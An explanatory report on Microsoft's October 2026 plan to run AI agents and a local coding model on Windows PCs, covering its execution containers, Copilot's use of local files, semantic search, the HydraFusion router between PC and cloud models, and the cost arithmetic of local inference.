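# Windows for hybrid intelligence: Microsoft's October 2026 plan to run AI agents and a coding model on PCs

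## What Microsoft announced on October 7, 2026

On October 7, 2026, at Dogpatch Studios in San Francisco, Microsoft presented "Windows for hybrid intelligence", its plan to make Windows a platform for AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as files, programs and websites. Hybrid intelligence is Microsoft's name for dividing AI work between models on the PC and models in the cloud. The same day, the company took the first orders for the Surface Laptop Ultra, a laptop designed to showcase the plan.

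Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, shared the stage with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes the laptop's main chip. Pavan Davuluri, the executive vice president for Windows and devices, explained the changes to the operating system. Jacob Andreou, the head of Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, described how the assistant would use them. Microsoft's *Windows and Surface October 2026 news* (2026), the official page for the event, also shows Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, on stage with Nadella and Huang. The page links to five posts, covering Windows, the Surface devices, software that confines agents, local models in GitHub Copilot (a separate product for programmers), and a coding model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

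On stage, Huang said, "We've reinvented the personal computer completely", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft and Nvidia launch Surface Laptop Ultra with RTX Spark*. Nadella predicted that people would stop asking whether a task runs on their own machine or in the cloud, The Straits Times reported in *Microsoft pushes AI vision with new, expensive Surface laptop* (2026).

### The three parts of the plan

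Davuluri described a secure platform for agents, "unmetered intelligence" and AI that fits into people's work, all on new PCs. The wording comes from Millward (2026), *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs*.

The security part relies on Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), software that confines an agent or its code to the files, networks and other resources a policy allows. Microsoft also added a way to distinguish an agent's actions from the user's, and tools that let companies set rules for many machines at once. In its main post of the day, *Building Windows for hybrid intelligence* (2026), Microsoft claimed that Windows is "the most secure platform for agents".

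"Unmetered intelligence" refers to AI that runs on the user's machine, so no cloud service charges for each use. The customer still pays for the computer and the electricity. Microsoft promised local models good enough for demanding work and a way to send each task to the PC or the cloud as appropriate. The routing uses HydraFusion, a system from Microsoft's GitHub division that chooses which model handles each part of a task.

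Most people would encounter the plan through Copilot. With the user's permission, the assistant would use files and recent activity on the PC, act on the machine, and hand some of its work to local models. Andreou gave the example of a tax return, for which Copilot would gather the necessary files from different parts of a laptop without contacting the cloud, making the job cheaper and faster (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*).

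### Models, tokens and processors

The AI models discussed here take in text and produce more text, one token at a time. A token is often part of a word, and cloud services charge by the token. Agents use many tokens because they typically resend the instructions, the files they have opened and the results so far to the model at every step of a task. A fifty-step job can therefore use far more tokens than a single question.

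*Windows, AI Agents and Hybrid Intelligence* (Quickenden, 2026) reports that Microsoft showed a coding model with 137 billion parameters running on a local machine in airplane mode at the event. Parameters, also called weights, are the learned numbers that make up a model. They must fit in the computer's memory for the model to run, which is the main obstacle to running a capable model on a PC. The demonstration shows that such a model can run without a connection, but not how good its answers are.

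Microsoft promised a context window of 256,000 tokens, or very roughly 190,000 English words, for the coding model on a PC. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. An agent needs a large window to work on a large program or a long set of documents, and that window takes up memory in addition to the model itself.

A local model runs on the user's own machine, so it can work offline and the text it handles can stay on that machine. A cloud model runs on specialized machines with more memory than any laptop, so it can be larger and is usually more capable. Microsoft acknowledged this gap when, as Millward reported, it described the new laptops as offering last year's frontier capabilities and much larger deskside machines as offering last quarter's.

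Three kinds of processor share the work in an AI PC:

- The central processing unit (CPU) runs Windows and ordinary programs. It is flexible, but it performs relatively few calculations at once.
- The graphics processing unit (GPU) performs thousands of similar calculations in parallel. Engineers developed it to draw images, and it suits AI because running a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers.
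- The neural processing unit (NPU) handles only the arithmetic of AI models, using little power. It is well suited to small, constant jobs such as blurring the background of a video call.

Microsoft introduced the Copilot+ PC label in 2024 for computers that meet a minimum standard of AI hardware, including an NPU. The machines announced in October carry the same label but depend far more on the GPU. On their chip platform, Nvidia's RTX Spark, the CPU and GPU share one pool of memory so that a large model can fit.

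### Why Microsoft wanted this

Microsoft entered the AI boom early by investing $13 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The alliance has since weakened. The two companies renegotiated it in 2025, and The Straits Times reported that Microsoft remains OpenAI's largest shareholder but now holds only a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Competitors can therefore obtain the technology that was once Microsoft's main advantage.

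Microsoft's position is even more awkward because Copilot runs mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies have launched document-creation tools that compete with Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Herrera said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lead in developing the most advanced language models, while Microsoft is looking for a role of its own.

Microsoft has begun to build its own models. It released seven in June 2026. In its post on that month's Build conference, Microsoft (2026) wrote that one of them, MAI-Thinking-1, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a coding test, though this was the company's own comparison. In October, its in-house models still powered only a few products, including GitHub Copilot.

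Nadella's argument at the event suits a company in this position. He said that a model by itself "doesn't do much for anything" and that it also needs memory, access to the user's information, and software that can direct several models and carry out actions. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) gives a longer version of these remarks. If he is right, much of the value lies in the layer around the model, which is what Microsoft sells, and who made the model matters less. But OpenAI and Anthropic can build such layers too, as their document tools suggest.

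Microsoft's other motive, and the one it stressed to customers, was cost. Companies cannot easily predict how many tokens an agent will use on a task. Monterie (2026) explains in *Microsoft introduceert hybride ai voor Windows 11* that dividing tasks between the PC and the cloud lowers the chance of an unexpectedly high bill. Microsoft may also save money when a customer pays a fixed subscription for Copilot, because it does not have to supply cloud computation for tasks that run on the customer's PC.

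Encouraging customers to run AI on their PCs is in some tension with Microsoft's cloud business, which is one of the largest in the world and earns money when customers use it. Herrera described the plan as a bet that being strong at every level, from devices to data centers, would give the company an advantage. Local AI is already popular with programmers, and in September Apple had introduced two desktop computers that it promoted for running AI locally. Microsoft risked losing some of this work to other companies' computers whether or not it encouraged the shift.

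### From Build to the October event

Most parts of the October plan were already public. Microsoft had sold "AI PCs" since 2024, at first with Qualcomm chips, and it then introduced many of the plan's other parts at Build, its annual developer conference. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), a post of June 2, offered developers an early preview of MXC. The company also announced the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, a small desktop computer for people who build AI software, and released MAI-Code-1, the predecessor of the coding model in the October plan. It told developers at Build that their programs could run on the device, in the cloud or across both "without trade-offs". That is hard to take literally, because routing tasks between the two is useful only if each has some disadvantage.

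At Build in June, Microsoft had also shown a wearable badge and a cube with a voice-activated screen. The October announcements included neither device, and Microsoft had given no update on either by the time of the event.

In September, Microsoft rebuilt the Copilot app to combine chat, coding and AI tools, and said it would add Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The company had released a confusing number of separate Copilots and drawn many complaints about how often Copilot appeared in Windows. At the October event, it tied the new app to the operating system so that the assistant, which had mostly worked in the cloud, could access the PC. Davuluri told GeekWire that Windows would keep serving human users while it took on work for agents.

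### What customers could get in October and by December

A generally available product is one that Microsoft considers finished and offers to customers at large, although some may need a particular license. A preview is an unfinished version for testing. Windows Insiders are volunteers who try early versions of Windows, and they receive some of the least settled features through the experimental channel.

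The table's statuses for October 7 come mainly from Millward's two reports on the event. "Not confirmed" means that Microsoft had scheduled or promised the item, but its release remains unverified.

| Item | Status on October 7 | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Execution Containers on Windows 11 | Generally available | Generally available |
| MXC support in further agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code | Upcoming | Not confirmed |
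| Policies for MXC in Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices | Due "soon" | In preview and rolling out in mid-November |
| Surface Laptop Ultra and RTX Spark PCs from Asus, Dell, HP, Lenovo and MSI | Pre-order | On sale from October 16, by Microsoft's schedule |
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | Pre-order; US shipping due in November | Not confirmed |
| Deskside Windows computers from Dell and HP, built on Nvidia's DGX Station | Due later in 2026 | Not confirmed |
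| HydraFusion routing between PC and cloud | Experimental preview due in October | Not confirmed |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, compressed to run on a PC | Promised for the new PCs | Not confirmed |
| Nvidia's Nemotron and DeepSeek V4 Flash, adapted for the new PCs | Promised | Not confirmed |
| Copilot features that use local files and local models | Due "in the coming months" | Not confirmed |
| Redesigned Windows Search | Rolling out to Windows Insiders | Wider release not confirmed |
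| Optional link between Copilot and Windows Search | Due in some markets later in 2026 | Not confirmed |

On October 7, customers could use MXC and order a computer. The Copilot features, which received the most emphasis at the event, had no firm release date. They were still unreleased twelve days later, when *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs* (Bowden, 2026) described them in the future tense.

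The clearest change since October has been in the controls for companies. At Ignite, its November conference for business customers, Microsoft presented MXC as a way to govern agents across an organization. Noureen (2026) described this shift of emphasis in *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*. Microsoft (2026) announced on November 17 that Intune "is rolling out" policies that limit which files and networks an agent in a container can reach, though only for supported agents. A day later, Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, listed Intune's controls over local agents, including MXC, as a preview. Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft can roll out a preview, but an administrator who read only Microsoft's announcement might expect a finished product.

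This is a common problem with Microsoft's announcements. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in the company's list of news from the conference, of which 76 were generally available on November 18. Another 109 were previews or open only to members of an early-access program called Frontier. A single announcement often mixed finished and unfinished parts. MXC's containers, for example, were generally available in October, but the Intune policies that a company would use to manage them on its employees' PCs were still in preview six weeks later.

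The rebuilt Copilot app was also being released in stages. Its new Home screen and built-in Office programs had reached customers by November 18, but its coding tool, Copilot Code, was open only to Frontier members, with general availability due in December. By then Nadella was presenting Copilot as the "new OS for work", as Kelly (2026) reported from Ignite in *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'*.

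## How Copilot reads files and acts on a Windows PC

For most of its history, Copilot on a PC was a chat window. To get help with a document, users had to attach it or paste in the text, then carry out the advice themselves. Under the October plan, Copilot would search the PC for material and do some of the work there.

Copilot would draw on files and recent activity, which Microsoft calls "local context." Chen (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Gets File and App Control in Windows*, gives the example of a half-written report that Copilot could consult without the user pasting it in. According to Millward, the actions Copilot would take on the PC include organizing files, checking the device's diagnostics, troubleshooting, writing code and carrying out multistep workflows.

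These abilities extend the app that Microsoft rebuilt in September around three modes called Home, Code and Autopilot. In Code, Copilot would build a Windows application from one written request and run the result inside an MXC container. Autopilot would gain access to local files and device controls, so it could work in the background instead of waiting for the next question.

Andreou said on stage that "Copilot now truly understands your PC", Herrera reported. Microsoft more accurately used the future tense in its main post of the day, reproduced as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, writing that Copilot "will be able to" use local context with the user's permission.

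### The request and the permission

Andreou's tax example is the most concrete task Microsoft has offered for the new Copilot. Herrera describes the promised result but not how Copilot would achieve it. But Microsoft has documented earlier Copilot features that perform many of the same steps, and those show how such a task could work.

If a user types "Gather everything I need for my 2026 tax return," Copilot first has to list what to look for, such as wage statements, records of bank interest, receipts and the previous year's return. The right list depends on the country and the person's circumstances, so a good assistant would ask a question or two. Andreou's example covers gathering the files, but not calculating the tax or filing the return.

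Next comes permission, which Microsoft has documented in several forms:

- In Copilot's settings, users can choose what the assistant may access, retrieve or read, as Microsoft (2025) explained in a June guide.
- Attaching a file and sending it gives Copilot permission to process that file, according to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows semantic search and new homepage begin rolling out* (2025).
- During a longer task, Copilot asks again before it starts certain parts of the job. Neowin's *Copilot on Windows can now work with your local files* describes these prompts in an earlier agent called Copilot Actions.

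The phrase "with your permission" in the October post could refer to any of these. For the tax task, approving every file could be as much work as collecting the files by hand. A single approval for the whole laptop would give Copilot access to medical letters and private photographs as well as the bank statements. A prompt for each folder or task would fall in between.

### Finding files by meaning

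A search by name will find "tax 2026.pdf" but miss a wage statement that a payroll system saved as "doc_88431.pdf", a file the user may have forgotten. To find it, the software has to search by what the file is about, which is called semantic search. The software does most of the work for this before anyone asks a question.

An indexing program opens each file and extracts the text. For a scan or a photograph, a separate model must first recognize the words or describe the picture. The program splits long documents into passages, and a small AI model converts each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Engineers train this second model so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program then stores each vector in an index, along with the location of the file.

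When the user makes a request, the same model converts it into a vector too, and the software looks for the closest matches in the index. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a request *q* and a document *d*, it is

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of each pair of matching numbers in the two vectors. Dividing by the vectors' lengths means only their direction affects the score. A score of 1 means they point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

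In a toy case with two numbers per vector, the request is (0.8, 0.6), the wage statement is (0.6, 0.8) and a holiday photograph is (−0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1. The wage statement scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, while the photograph scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The software would rank the wage statement first even though its name doesn't indicate what it contains.

This method ranks files but has no built-in check that the list is complete. If the user never downloaded one bank's statement, the search will still return the closest matches it finds. Wage statements from 2025 and 2026 also have almost the same meaning, so the software needs the date to separate them. An incomplete list hardly matters in a search for holiday photographs, but a missing income statement could make a tax return wrong.

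Microsoft has disclosed that it uses semantic search, but not how the October version of Copilot would use it. The company first tested an improved search on Copilot+ PCs in Windows itself, in a preview that *Previewing improved Windows Search on Copilot PCs with Windows Insiders* (2025) announced that January. In August 2025, it began testing semantic file search in the Copilot app, also on Copilot+ PCs. The two searches were similar, but the app let users choose what Copilot could read, as *Copilot on Windows App Adds Semantic File Search and New Homepage* noted. Copilot could already search by file name, type and date of last change, which would help distinguish similar documents from different years.

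The August version also had a home screen that listed recently opened files. Copilot took the list from the standard "Recent" folder in Windows, and Microsoft said it did not scan the whole system or upload anything automatically. That list is too narrow for the tax task, because it may not include a statement that the user saved in February and never reopened. Gathering files from across a laptop requires a broader index and broader access.

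### Reading the files and acting on them

Once Copilot has a list of candidate files, software extracts their text and places it in the model's context window, where the model can check the year, the name and the type of document. Microsoft has documented part of this ability, giving the extraction of information from a PDF as one example for Copilot Actions. Andreou's version adds the promise that all of this can happen on the PC.

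Then Copilot must do something with the files, such as copying them into one folder. An agent can operate a computer in two ways.

One way an agent can act on a PC is through a defined interface. A program publishes a list of the operations it offers and the information each one needs. To copy a file, for instance, the agent supplies the file's location and its destination. The model writes a request in the required format, and the program carries it out and returns a structured reply reporting success or an error. This is fast and fairly dependable, but it works only if somebody has built the interface.

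The other way is to use the screen as a person would. The agent takes a screenshot, and a model identifies the buttons and text in it and chooses where to click or what to type. The agent then takes another screenshot to see what happened. This method can work with almost any program, including an old tax package that wasn't designed for agents. But it is slower, and an unexpected pop-up window or a moved button can cause mistakes.

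Microsoft has built tools for the first method. At its Ignite conference in November 2025, it released a public preview of Windows support for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to connect to apps and tools. The preview included a registry of available connectors and two made by Microsoft, one for File Explorer and one for system settings. With the user's consent, an agent can use the File Explorer connector to retrieve, manage and organize local files, which is nearly everything the last part of the tax task requires.

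Copilot Actions seems closer to the second method. It began as a web tool that could book a restaurant table or order groceries. In October 2025, Microsoft's *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025) announced that it would extend to files on the PC, and Windows Insiders began receiving that version a month later. The agent works by "interacting with desktop and web applications", according to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows Copilot Actions begins rolling out to Windows Insiders* (2025). It runs in an Agent Workspace, which the company compared to a second desktop just for Copilot. PC Gamer's *Apparently Windows 11 becoming agentic AI means letting the bots rummage* explains that this workspace is separate from the user's account, which lets Windows give the agent narrower permissions.

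Microsoft did not specify in its October summary which method the new Copilot would use. A sensible design would use connectors where they exist and otherwise work through the screen.

Copilot Actions also shows how the assistant might report back. The user can watch it work or do something else, step in or stop it at any point, and review the completed tasks afterward. Agents that run in MXC containers should also be able to report that a missing permission prevented them from finishing. This would be valuable for a tax return, because a user who learns that Copilot could not open the "Bank" folder can fix the problem instead of assuming that the files are complete.

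Microsoft has documented versions of the permission, search, reading, action and review steps, but in separate features that are mostly previews. It has only described the combined process. In Neowin's account of Copilot Actions, the user first selects a group of files and tells Copilot what to do with them, such as straightening photos and deleting duplicates. In the tax example, Copilot would have to choose the files itself, which is harder. Microsoft warned that even the simpler version was experimental and might make mistakes.

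### The new Windows Search

The first part of the plan to reach users was a modest change to Windows Search, the box on the taskbar, which can now carry out simple commands as well as find things. A user can type "turn on Bluetooth" or "switch to dark mode" and make the change there, without opening the Settings app. Other commands mute the sound, adjust the volume, minimize every window or place two apps side by side. *Microsoft just changed what Windows Search can do on Windows 11* (Huculak, 2026) describes this as a move toward a command interface for Windows.

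Unlike an agent's task, each of these commands triggers a single action, which the user can usually reverse in a second. The software does not have to plan a series of steps or read the contents of a file. Confusing "mute" with "minimize" does little harm, but Chen noted that Microsoft had not publicly said how Search would handle ambiguous commands.

Chen and Kitson (2026), in *Microsoft presents new Windows features and Surface Laptop Ultra*, both refer to "thousands" of quick actions, but Huculak reported that Microsoft was starting with the actions people use most and would add more over time. Both accounts can be true if "thousands" includes different ways of phrasing a command, or commands still to come. Kitson also lists sending text messages among the autumn's features, but Huculak described that as a later addition for people who have connected a phone to the PC.

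Microsoft began fixing Search before it added commands. On July 13, 2026, it released eight improvements to Insiders, including a simpler home screen and better matching of apps and files. PPC Land's *Microsoft kills ads in Windows Search hands users an opt out* reports that the company chose to improve reliability and clarity first and leave deeper changes to how results are ranked for later.

In October, Microsoft rebuilt the interface with WinUI 3, its modern toolkit for Windows apps. Results now appear in a single list. Microsoft removed the large preview pane beside it because, according to the company's data, nearly all clicks went to the list. The new version also handles typos and synonyms better. Microsoft claimed that it was substantially faster and used substantially less memory in early testing, but the launch coverage gives no figures.

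Microsoft also planned to add, by the end of the year, file previews within the results, category filters, and direct answers from the web to questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. It planned to bring the new Search to the Start menu in 2027.

The link to Copilot is a separate, optional addition for some markets. Windows Central's *Windows 11’s new Search experience raises big questions* explains that a person could ask a question in the Search box, read Copilot's answer there and open the Copilot app to continue the conversation. When Microsoft put Copilot into the taskbar's search in 2025, the feature used existing Windows functions to list apps, files and settings, and Microsoft said this gave Copilot no access to their content. People deciding whether to turn on the new link would need to know if it keeps that separation.

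### Which PCs qualify and what had arrived

The October Copilot features are for Copilot+ PCs, which must have an NPU capable of at least 40 trillion operations per second, 16 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage. Chen reported that the features would arrive at different times depending on the device, market and chip.

The restriction is a change from a year earlier. Axios' *Microsoft's new AI tools hit Windows* (2025) reported that the October 2025 features, including Copilot Actions on local files, were for every Windows 11 PC. An assistant can therefore act on files without special hardware, at least if the model runs in the cloud. Local models are a better reason for the restriction, since they need a capable processor and enough memory. Microsoft also has a commercial reason for it. Bowden described the new features as following "a period of stagnation" for Copilot+ PCs, and owners had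 few reasons to care about the label.

| Feature | Which PCs | What the user must do | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic file search in the Copilot app | Copilot+ PCs | Join the Insider program; choose in Copilot's settings what it may read | Insider testing began in August 2025; wider release not confirmed |
| Copilot Actions on local files | Windows 11 PCs | Join the Insider program; use the experimental feature in Copilot Labs | Insider testing began in November 2025; wider release not confirmed |
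| New Windows Search | Windows 11 PCs; no Copilot+ PC needed | Join the Insider program | In the last stage of testing |
| Copilot answers in Windows Search | PCs in selected markets | Opt in | Due in 2026; release not confirmed |
| October's local context, actions and models in Copilot | Copilot+ PCs | Give Copilot permission | Due "in the coming months"; release not confirmed |

Microsoft opened the new Windows search to some Insiders in the experimental channel on October 7 and had added features by the end of the month (Giret, 2026, *New Windows Search Experience With Inline Actions Adds Additional Features for Insiders*). On November 13, it began to reach the Release Preview channel, where Microsoft tests software shortly before general release (Giret, 2026, *New Windows Search Experience With Inline Actions Comes to Release Preview Insiders*).

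Huculak (2026) tested a batch of Insider features in mid-November and concluded in *I tested Windows 11’s latest features* that Search was "finally becoming useful". This is one experienced reviewer's impression of the simple commands, not a measurement of speed or accuracy. Andreou's tax task has not yet had a comparable test. A fair one would need a laptop with misnamed files, several years of similar statements and at least one missing document.

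## How work is divided between the PC and the cloud

A PC that handles some AI work itself needs software, called a router, to decide which tasks to run locally and which to send to the cloud. For Andreou's tax return, a router might have a local model search for documents and send a hard question about one of them to a larger model in the cloud. Microsoft has explained routing in most detail for GitHub Copilot, its product for programmers.

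On October 7, *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot* (Nikoletich and Schaefer, 2026) announced that GitHub Copilot would begin choosing between the PC and the cloud "by the end of the month", starting with RTX Spark PCs. Copilot would coordinate the two "behind the scenes", so programmers would not have to manage the choice.

### What the router considers

Programmers can let a feature called Auto choose the model or select a local one themselves, according to *깃허브 코파일럿, 윈도우서 로컬 모델 쓴다…기기용이 터미널 평가서 클라우드판 앞질렀다* (송, 2026). Both options apply to the GitHub Copilot app, Microsoft's code editor VS Code, and Copilot CLI, which runs in a text-only terminal. Employers can restrict the options. When GitHub extended a preview of its HydraFusion router to more programs in September, business customers could use it only if an administrator allowed preview features (GitHub,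 2026).

The router's choice also depends on which models are available, and a PC can run a local model only if it has enough memory. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* recommends more than 120 GB for the company's coding model, far more than most PCs have.

HydraFusion also looks for signs of how much reasoning, code writing, debugging and tool use a request will require. Renaming a variable needs little of any of these, while diagnosing a program that crashes once a week on one customer's server may need a lot of reasoning and debugging.

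Finally, the router's choice depends on the conversation so far. A model caches intermediate results from a long conversation so that it does not have to process the same text again at every step. Another model generally cannot use that cache and has to read the text from the beginning. According to Microsoft figures reported by 송, the local coding model reads about 770 tokens per second with a context of 128,000 tokens. If a conversation of that length moved from the cloud to the PC, the user would wait nearly three minutes for the local model to start replying.

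Auto therefore takes the cache into account when it divides a long session. Leaving an easy question with an expensive cloud model can make sense because that model has already processed the necessary context.

### Predicting difficulty, or trying and checking

One general method of routing is to predict which model a task needs before any model starts work. Engineers give a small model many sample tasks and record which ones it solves. They then train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to predict from the request alone whether the small model will succeed. The router might use the small model whenever the classifier gives it at least an 80% chance of success. This is quick, but the classifier has to judge the task before any model has examined the problem.

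The other method is a cascade. A cheap model tries first, a check accepts or rejects its answer, and a stronger model takes over the rejected tasks. If the first attempt costs *c*, the check costs *g*, the stronger model costs *C*, and the check rejects a share *r* of attempts, the average cost of a task is

*c* + *g* + *rC*

The cascade saves money when the cost of an attempt and a check, *c* + *g*, is less than (1 − *r*)*C*, the average cost of the stronger-model calls it avoids. Suppose an attempt costs $1, a check $0.20 and the stronger model $10. If the check rejects 29% of attempts (*r* = 0.29), the average cost is $4.10, a saving of 59%. If it rejects 90%, the average is $10.20, which is more than the cost of using the stronger model from the start.

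The check also affects quality. Suppose the cheap model solves 70 of 100 tasks. The check approves 65 of those correct answers but also 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The remaining 29 tasks go to the stronger model, which solves 20, so the user gets 85 correct answers. If the stronger model alone would have solved 88, the user loses only three correct answers in exchange for a large saving. But the tasks behind the six wrong answers that passed the check never go to the stronger model, and the user has no obvious reason to doubt those answers.

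Trying a task on the PC first costs almost nothing, but it takes time. If the local model fails after four minutes and the cloud model then takes two, the user waits six minutes instead of the two it would have taken in the cloud alone.

### HydraFusion and its measured savings

HydraFusion combines both methods. It predicts which way of working suits a request, and a cascade is one of the possibilities. In GitHub's *Project HydraFusion*, the company describes three workflows:

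- Single: one model does the whole task.
- Cascade: an efficient model writes a draft, and a "quality gate" accepts it or passes the task to a stronger model.
- Critique: one model writes a draft, a model from a different family reviews it without being able to change any files, and the first model revises its work once.

GitHub's engineers set the thresholds between these workflows using beam search, an automated method that keeps a few of the best candidate rules at each stage and builds on them. They compared each candidate with a fixed baseline on quality, cost and how it failed.

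GitHub then tested HydraFusion against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on three sets of coding tasks. Quality is the share of tasks each system verifiably solved. Costs are estimates that include rejected drafts, reviews and retries.

| Test | What it contains | Cost compared with Opus 5 | Quality compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.1 | Multistep tasks in a terminal | 67% lower | 4.9 points higher |
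| DeepSWE | Changes that involve many files in a large project | 36% lower | 1.5 points lower |
| CheckpointBench | GitHub's own collection of real Copilot sessions | 65% lower | 0.1 points lower |

A mixture of models can beat a single strong model because different models make different mistakes, and a model reviewing a draft may catch an error that the model that wrote it missed. But GitHub refined HydraFusion repeatedly on these same three tests and reported the best configuration it found, so the savings would probably be smaller on unfamiliar work. They were much smaller on DeepSWE, which GitHub considers more demanding.

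On October 28, GitHub (2026) merged HydraFusion with Auto and made the result generally available as Copilot Fusion. Auto chose one model for each request, while HydraFusion could coordinate several within a request. The user now sets an effort level (Standard, High or Max), and Copilot Fusion chooses which model or models to use.

Outsiders have measured savings too. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that Fusion Max cost an average of $5.59 per task, compared with $11.42 for Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting. Fusion scored two points lower, according to *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance* (Franzen, 2026). On the public leaderboard for a newer test, Terminal-Bench 4.1, Fusion Max solved 71.2% of tasks. GitHub (2026) said in November that this was 5.4 points ahead of Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2,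 at 57% and 88% lower cost respectively. Whether Fusion beats the best single model seems to depend on the test, but it cost much less in all of these results.

These savings all came from tests that compared mixtures of cloud models with a single cloud model, with no model running on a PC. The tests are good evidence that routing can save money, but Microsoft's plan also requires the router to recognize which tasks a compressed model on a laptop can handle, which the tests did not measure.

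### Local models inside GitHub Copilot

Programmers could use local models with some of GitHub's tools before October. Copilot CLI gained support for them in April, as *Copilot CLI now supports BYOK and local models* (GitHub, 2026) announced. In August, Microsoft (2026) added support for them to Intelligent Terminal, where GitHub Copilot and other agents can work. Users chose and connected the model themselves in both tools. The October plan added a Microsoft coding model and a router that would determine when to use it.

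By November 4, the model was running in the GitHub Copilot app. That day, *Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs* (Vijayan, 2026) showed it on an RTX Spark machine, searching a project for unused code and outdated settings and writing a plan to remove them. In *Local AI in GitHub Copilot*, a developer who blogs as El Bruno (2026) described running it the same day on a different computer.

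Automatic routing between the PC and the cloud was still unconfirmed in early December. GitHub's November update brought Copilot Fusion to its website, Visual Studio and test versions of its mobile apps. It also added Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and Microsoft's MAI-Code-2 to the models that Fusion can choose from. GitHub did not say in the update whether Fusion can choose a model that runs on the user's PC.

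### When a model fails or a task outgrows it

Before starting, HydraFusion checks that its chosen models are available and that it has a fallback. Each stage has a time limit. If a draft does not pass the quality gate, a stronger model takes over. If the user cancels or the result fails validation, HydraFusion leaves the user's code unchanged.

GitHub developed these rules for models in the cloud, where the user does not have to think about memory. El Bruno had trouble running a model locally on a computer with hundreds of gigabytes of ordinary memory and four Nvidia T4 graphics processors with 16 GB each. At first the Copilot app could not find the program that runs the model. After El Bruno fixed that, the model failed to start because the graphics processors ran out of memory.

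The model would not run because the app had set the context window to its maximum of about 262,000 tokens. The four processors had 64 GB of memory between them. The model's weights took up 52 GB, and the cache for such a long context needed more than the remaining 12 GB. According to 송, Microsoft puts peak memory use with a full window at 75.5 GB. El Bruno got the model running by reducing the window.

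El Bruno had selected the local model directly and was not using an RTX Spark machine, so this did not test the automatic router. But a router would have to account for the same problem, because an agent's context grows as it opens files and receives results from its tools. A task that fits in the local model's context window at first may outgrow it later. The software could then drop or summarize older material, or move the task to a cloud model with a larger context window.

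### Where routing goes wrong

The wording of a request is a poor guide to its difficulty. "Fix the date on the invoice page" might mean changing one line, or it might mean correcting a company database that has recorded every time in the wrong time zone. A classifier that receives only the request would probably send both jobs to the local model. A cascade can still send the harder job to the cloud after the local model has tried it, but only if its check detects that a plausible repair has missed the real cause.

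Switching models can also lose information. If the router passes on only a summary of the conversation, it may omit that the user rejected a certain solution twenty minutes earlier. Passing on the whole conversation avoids this, but the new model has to read it all, and a cloud service may charge for that. When GitHub launched the HydraFusion preview, it recommended self-contained tasks that a user could describe in a single prompt, and said it would work on longer sessions next. It gave this advice even though HydraFusion had almost matched Opus 5 on CheckpointBench, which consists of sessions with several exchanges.

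Quality may also vary from one request to the next. Programmers learn what a particular model does well and where to check its work, but this is harder when the router switches models for them. In September, GitHub made it easier to see what HydraFusion was doing at each step. That helps, but a programmer who has to watch the router closely loses some of its convenience.

### Testing "unmetered intelligence"

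Microsoft AI promised "zero inference charges for local model calls". This promise is narrower than "unmetered intelligence", since any part of a task that goes to the cloud can still add to the bill. For instance, GitHub Copilot charges the provider's list price for GPT-6.1 Terra (GitHub, 2026).

The hardware also limits how many tokens a PC can generate. Vijayan reported a median speed of about 51 tokens per second on RTX Spark with a long context. At that rate, a PC running nonstop would generate about 4.4 million tokens a day.

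Microsoft's Surface RTX Spark Dev Box costs $5,999. Suppose it writes at that speed, draws 200 watts while working, and runs on electricity that costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. One million tokens would take 5.4 hours and use about $0.22 of electricity. If a cloud service charges *P* dollars per million tokens, the machine pays for itself after

5,999 / (*P* − 0.22) million tokens

Cloud prices differ greatly between models, so the table uses three illustrative prices. A working year means 220 days, with the machine generating output continuously for eight hours each day.

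| Assumed cloud price per million tokens written | Tokens needed to recover $5,999 | Time if the machine never stops | Time in working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 3.4 billion | 2.1 years | 10.4 |
| $5 | 1.25 billion | 9 months | 3.9 |
| $10 | 610 million | 4.6 months | 1.9 |

The table leaves out the tokens that a model reads, which cloud services also charge for, usually at a lower rate. Including them favors the PC, because agents read much more than they write. Suppose the agent reads ten new tokens for each one it writes, and the cloud service charges $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. The Dev Box would then pay for itself after reading 4.1 billion tokens and writing about 410 million. At the local reading speed given above, that would take 2.1 working years instead of 3.9.

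At the average costs per task that Artificial Analysis measured in October, $5,999 would pay for about 1,070 tasks with Fusion Max or 525 with Claude Code and Opus 5.5. At ten tasks a week, that would last about two years with Fusion Max and one year with Claude Code. But these estimates assume that the local model could do the same work, and Copilot needs a router to send difficult tasks elsewhere because it can't do all of them.

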